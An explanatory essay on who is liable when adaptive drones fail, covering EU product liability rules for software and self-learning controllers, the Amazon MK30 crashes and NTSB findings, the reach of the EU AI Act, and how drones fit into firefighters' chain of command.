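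Part 108 would also change who must avoid a collision. According to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), the proposal generally gives the drone priority over crewed aircraft, except over aircraft that broadcast their position and in busy airspace, near airports and over the most densely populated areas. The pilot of an old aircraft without a transmitter would therefore have to give way to a drone that is very hard to see from a cockpit. If they collided, the drone's owner could argue that the pilot broke the rule. According to AVweb, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding such collisions.

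### When a drone is a defective product

The woman can also claim against the manufacturer. In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. A drone that went on sale a month before that date generally stays under the old rules, even if it crashes in 2030.

Some companies build drones for their own fleets and never sell them. They can still be liable under the directive, because "puts into service" includes a drone's first commercial use.

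Only a natural person can claim, so the operating company cannot use the directive to recover the price of its wrecked drone. The woman can claim for her injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for a broken phone unless she uses it only for work. She has to prove that the drone was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

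Software counts as a product in its own right, so she can sue the supplier of a defective flight controller as well as the manufacturer that built it into the drone. If both are liable, she can claim the whole €60,000 from either and leave them to settle their shares. Free, open-source software that people develop outside a business is exempt. Volunteers who contribute to the PX4 flight controller would not be liable, but a company that sells a drone with PX4 inside would be.

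The directive also helps with the problem that she has no data. If she can make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the drone was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has.
- The drone broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
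- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal use.

A delivery drone that drops onto a pavement in calm weather seems a clear case of obvious malfunction. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption that the drone was defective, for example by showing that a bird hit it. If the technical questions are still too difficult for the claimant after evidence has been disclosed, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is likely.

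The directive works through national laws, which member states must adapt by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a claimant there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the claimant may have a claim against the state for the delay.

The laws will also differ on an important defence, which normally lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Finland and Luxembourg excluded this defence under the 1985 directive. States may keep existing exclusions or introduce new ones for particular products.

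### A frozen model, a faulty update and learning in flight

Suppose the drone compensated for the worn motor with a neural network that the developer had trained and frozen before the sale. The woman's lawyers can ask for the network and the recorded sensor data, and an expert can replay the flight with an alarm set to sound when the hover command reaches 80%. If the alarm would have sounded ten minutes before the fall, the lawyers have strong evidence that the design was unsafe.

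The manufacturer might say that the operating company skipped an inspection. That may help it recover money from the company, but does not reduce what it owes the woman. The defence about scientific knowledge would also fail, because engineers have known since the X-15 that adaptive control can hide faults.

Suppose the drone was safe when the company bought it, but an update six months later accidentally disabled the alarm. Under the 1985 rules, the manufacturer could argue that the defect did not exist at the time of sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect came from software within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer retains control as long as it can supply updates itself or through someone else. It is also liable if it fails to supply an update that the drone needs to stay safe. But if it offered the update and the operating company never installed it, that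 failure may be outside the manufacturer's control.

Learning in flight makes the evidence harder to obtain. Suppose that over 2,000 flights the software gradually learned to tolerate less thrust in reserve. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. The manufacturer therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody programmed the lower reserve.

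But if the software overwrote each learned value with the next, the manufacturer has no history to disclose. The duty covers only evidence that it has, and the directive does not oblige it to record anything. The woman could still rely on the obvious malfunction, or on the difficulty of proving what the software had learned. So she might well be compensated without anyone finding out why the drone fell, which would do nothing to protect the next person under the same type of drone.

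The directive could treat an adaptive drone as a new product if its adaptation counts as a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it changes the drone's original performance in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee and also increases the risk. The recitals mention continuous learning as one way this can happen. A manufacturer that specifies in advance which values may change, and how far, can show that it foresaw the change. It would have to set these limits anyway to keep the controller within proven bounds.

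American product law varies by state, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In many states the woman would have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as an alarm on the hover command, would have prevented the accident. She would also have broad rights to demand documents before trial.

### Two crashes in Oregon

A software update can bring down several aircraft. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents, determined that one of them lost power because of "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the agency's entry, records no injuries.

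The press supplied most of the other details. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), citing NTSB documents reviewed by Bloomberg, reports that faulty lidar readings caused the software to register the drones as having landed. The software shut down all six propellers of the first drone at a height of 66 metres, and those of the second four minutes later at about 56 metres.

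The accounts disagree about whether it was raining. Claims Journal reports that the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain and that the drones were flying through a light shower. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area. Both could be right if the shower missed the weather station. The accounts agree that an update led to wrong altitude readings, which matters most for liability because a delivery drone should be able to tell light rain from the ground.

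Three people familiar with the MK30 drone told Bloomberg that Amazon had removed a backup used in the previous model, the MK27. The MK27 had two metal switches on its underside that were pushed in on landing, and its software registered a landing only if at least two of three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) detected one. Amazon called the report misleading. It said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer than the MK27, and that no one could assume the old system would have prevented the crashes.

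Whether the switches would have helped depends on how often they fail together. Suppose the lidar wrongly reports the ground on 1 flight in 10,000, and each switch jams in the pressed position on 1 flight in 1,000. If all failures are independent, two sensors are wrong together on about 1 flight in 800,000. But if mud or ice jams both switches in a tenth of the cases in which one jams, they outvote a correct lidar on 1 flight in 10,000. The old design would then shut down in mid-air about as often as a drone that relied on the lidar alone. Amazon therefore has a point in general, but if the lidar gave a false reading while both switches worked, the vote would have kept the propellers running.

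A consistency check like the one in the ASTM standard could also reject a sudden jump to zero, since even a drone in free fall needs more than three and a half seconds to drop 66 metres.

Amazon both designs and flies the MK30, so a victim would not have to work out which of several companies to sue. But a separate operator would have had its own reasons to ask the manufacturer why the switches were gone and to demand test results for each update. When one company does both jobs, this pressure has to come from the regulator or from inside the company.

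### A safety function that caused a crash

Another accident at Pendleton, on 21 February 2025, involved a function that was meant to protect people. Amazon was testing Safe Contingent Land, which makes the MK30 look for a clear place to land when it meets an obstacle, bad weather or several system failures. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), staff had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30 while it was hovering. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but hit the cart. It came to a stop on the ground, then rose again unexpectedly, began to oscillate and crashed.

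The software had flown the drone into one hazard while avoiding another, a problem that such a test should reveal. No one was hurt, and we can learn little from the failure about how often the function works in ordinary service.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the unmanned aircraft system's "failure to maintain clearance from an obstacle". Its list of findings also includes "Aircraft control - Pilot" under personnel issues, although the report describes no mistake by the remote pilot. The agency may have used a standard category from crewed aviation, but a reader who saw only the list could conclude that a person had flown the drone into the cart. Investigators of adaptive drones need categories that separate a pilot's command from the software's own action.

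The agency did not travel to the scene, and it relied on Amazon's statement that nothing on the drone had malfunctioned before the crash. Relying on the company is reasonable for a test crash without injuries. If the drone had fallen on a bystander, someone independent of Amazon would have needed to check that statement against the flight data.

### The crane in Arizona

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The NTSB records copied by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025) give facts but no probable cause.

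Amazon's ground crews scanned the surroundings from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That day they finished the morning scan at about 6:58 and found no obstacle. Workers erected the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. The drones' planned altitude was about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197.3 feet, which left a gap of less than three feet even if both figures were exact. Without the accident, the crane could have stood in the flight path for four hours before the midday scan.

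| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:58 | Ground crews scan the area and find nothing |
| 7:30–8:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 9:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 9:49:03 | Its data stop, about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 9:56:25 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 9:58:08 | Contact with it ends, about 160 feet east of the crane |

The second drone thus left 7 minutes and 22 seconds after the first stopped recording. The narrative of the second strike, also on NTSB Reports (2025), does not mention what staff could see during those minutes or whether they had authority to stop the next flight. Responsibility depends heavily on these facts. If the loss of the first drone appeared on a screen, the company had time to prevent the second collision. If nobody received an alert, the people who designed the monitoring are more at fault than the person watching.

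The second drone had descended from about 200 to 60 feet in the last four seconds. FLYING notes that it is unclear whether the descent happened before the impact. Since the drone was flying east and its last position was east of the crane, it may already have hit the boom and been falling. An investigator could check this against the motor commands.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, told the FAA that the two strikes seemed to indicate a systemic problem. That is plausible, because both drones depended on the same scan and followed a similar route. Unlike one pilot's failure to see a crane, an error in a shared map can affect a whole fleet. Software that adapts to each drone's motors does not correct errors in the map.

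Amazon paused deliveries in the area and announced the next day that it would resume on Friday, two days after the collisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). A cautious general rule would hold all flights on a route as soon as one drone disappears without explanation. Each flight takes only a few minutes, so the company would lose little by waiting for someone to check what happened.

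### Why safety investigators do not assign blame

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not decide who is at fault. Federal rules describe its investigations as having "no formal issues and no adverse parties". The EU also separates accident investigation from deciding fault, following an international standard.

The main reason is that investigators need people to talk. An engineer who has just released a faulty update can save others by admitting it within the hour. If the admission would go straight to a court, a lawyer would probably advise silence. The company also knows its software best, so investigators need its staff to help read the logs.

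In court, the woman and the manufacturer must both be able to question witnesses and challenge the evidence. The NTSB relies partly on the manufacturer's account, which has not been tested in this way. American law therefore bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The agency publishes a separate factual report that a court may admit. The woman could use its record of the flight track and the time of the software update, but she would need her own expert to argue that the update caused the fall.

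In Bovens's terms, several forums together hold the company to account. The NTSB asks for explanations and publishes its judgement about the cause, the FAA can restrict or fine the company, and a court can make it pay damages. This arrangement works well if each forum can obtain the evidence it needs. The disclosure rules of the new EU directive and the American rights to demand documents are therefore important, since neither depends on what a safety agency decides to publish.

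Smaller accidents may never receive an independent investigation. In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone cut an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas, then made a contingency landing. Amazon itself reported the accident and paid for the repair. FLYING reports that the FAA investigated but the NTSB declined to. That decision is understandable because nobody was hurt, but minor accidents can reveal problems in a fleet while doing little harm.

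A drone from a light-show swarm seriously injured a child in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024. Several drones lost control and descended rapidly, and one struck the child in the face and chest, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. In such a case, the family needs compensation long before anyone can explain how the drones interacted. Liability without proof of fault makes this possible while the investigation continues.

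### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act of 2024 affects the flight software of adaptive drones mainly indirectly. The Act has detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, including record-keeping, human oversight and risk management. But most of the Act does not apply directly to the safety components of products in certain sectors, including civil aviation and its drones. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future aviation rules.

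The woman therefore probably can't base her claim on the lack of a log, even though the AI Act would require one for other high-risk systems. Leaving such requirements to aviation rules is defensible, because aviation authorities know more about flight control than a general AI regulator does. But until those rules include equivalent duties, a manufacturer can comply with the Act without recording how its controller changed.

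Other parts of the Act can apply depending on how a drone is used. Police who use a drone to identify faces in a crowd come under its rules on biometric identification. Its list of high-risk uses also includes systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services and systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. Software that decides which of two patients should get a defibrillator first may well be on this list, though a drone that only carries the defibrillator to an address is not. The Act does not cover systems exclusively for military use, so it could apply to search software used in a flood but not to the same software used only in war.

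### When firefighters work with drones

An emergency drone also has to fit into a chain of command. Dolata and Schwabe (2024) tested a drone system that used sound, lights and a screen to interact with firefighters. They interviewed firefighters and others involved in two field trials. Participants found the visual signals adequate but had more difficulty with the audio instructions. Such interviews are useful for finding out what confuses people, but they do not show whether crews with drones put out fires faster or have fewer accidents, and two trials cannot cover all the conditions of a real fire.

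A drone's place in the chain of command remains uncertain. Suppose a drone detects that a roof is about to collapse and tells two firefighters to leave, but their officer has ordered them to stay. If a human colleague shouted the same warning, the firefighters could judge it by that person's rank and reputation. With the drone, they have to decide within seconds whether the message is an order, advice or a false alarm. If they leave and someone inside dies, or if they stay and the roof falls, an inquiry will ask whose instruction they should have followed.

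The fire service can settle this before the fire. For example, it could decide that the drone only reports what its sensors detect and an officer gives all orders, except that any crew may leave immediately after a collapse warning. The service would then answer for that exception, and the two firefighters would not have to defend a choice they had no time to consider.

In a disaster, a drone may also help decide which casualties need treatment first. Longo asks who checks these remote assessments against clinical judgement, and who is clinically responsible. A change of sensor makes this harder to settle, as it did for the officer searching for military trucks. If smoke forces the drone to switch to an infrared camera, it may no longer detect bleeding. A doctor can reasonably take responsibility only if the drone's message includes the image, the sensor used and what that sensor cannot detect.

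Longo also asks whether the logs of such systems are for debugging, training, incident review or evidence, and whether data about operators could be used to evaluate them. If firefighters expect every override to count against them, some will follow the drone even when they distrust it. Fire services could separate these uses, as aviation does, by letting a safety team study every override but requiring managers to have a formal reason, such as an injury or a suspected offence, before using the same log against a crew member.
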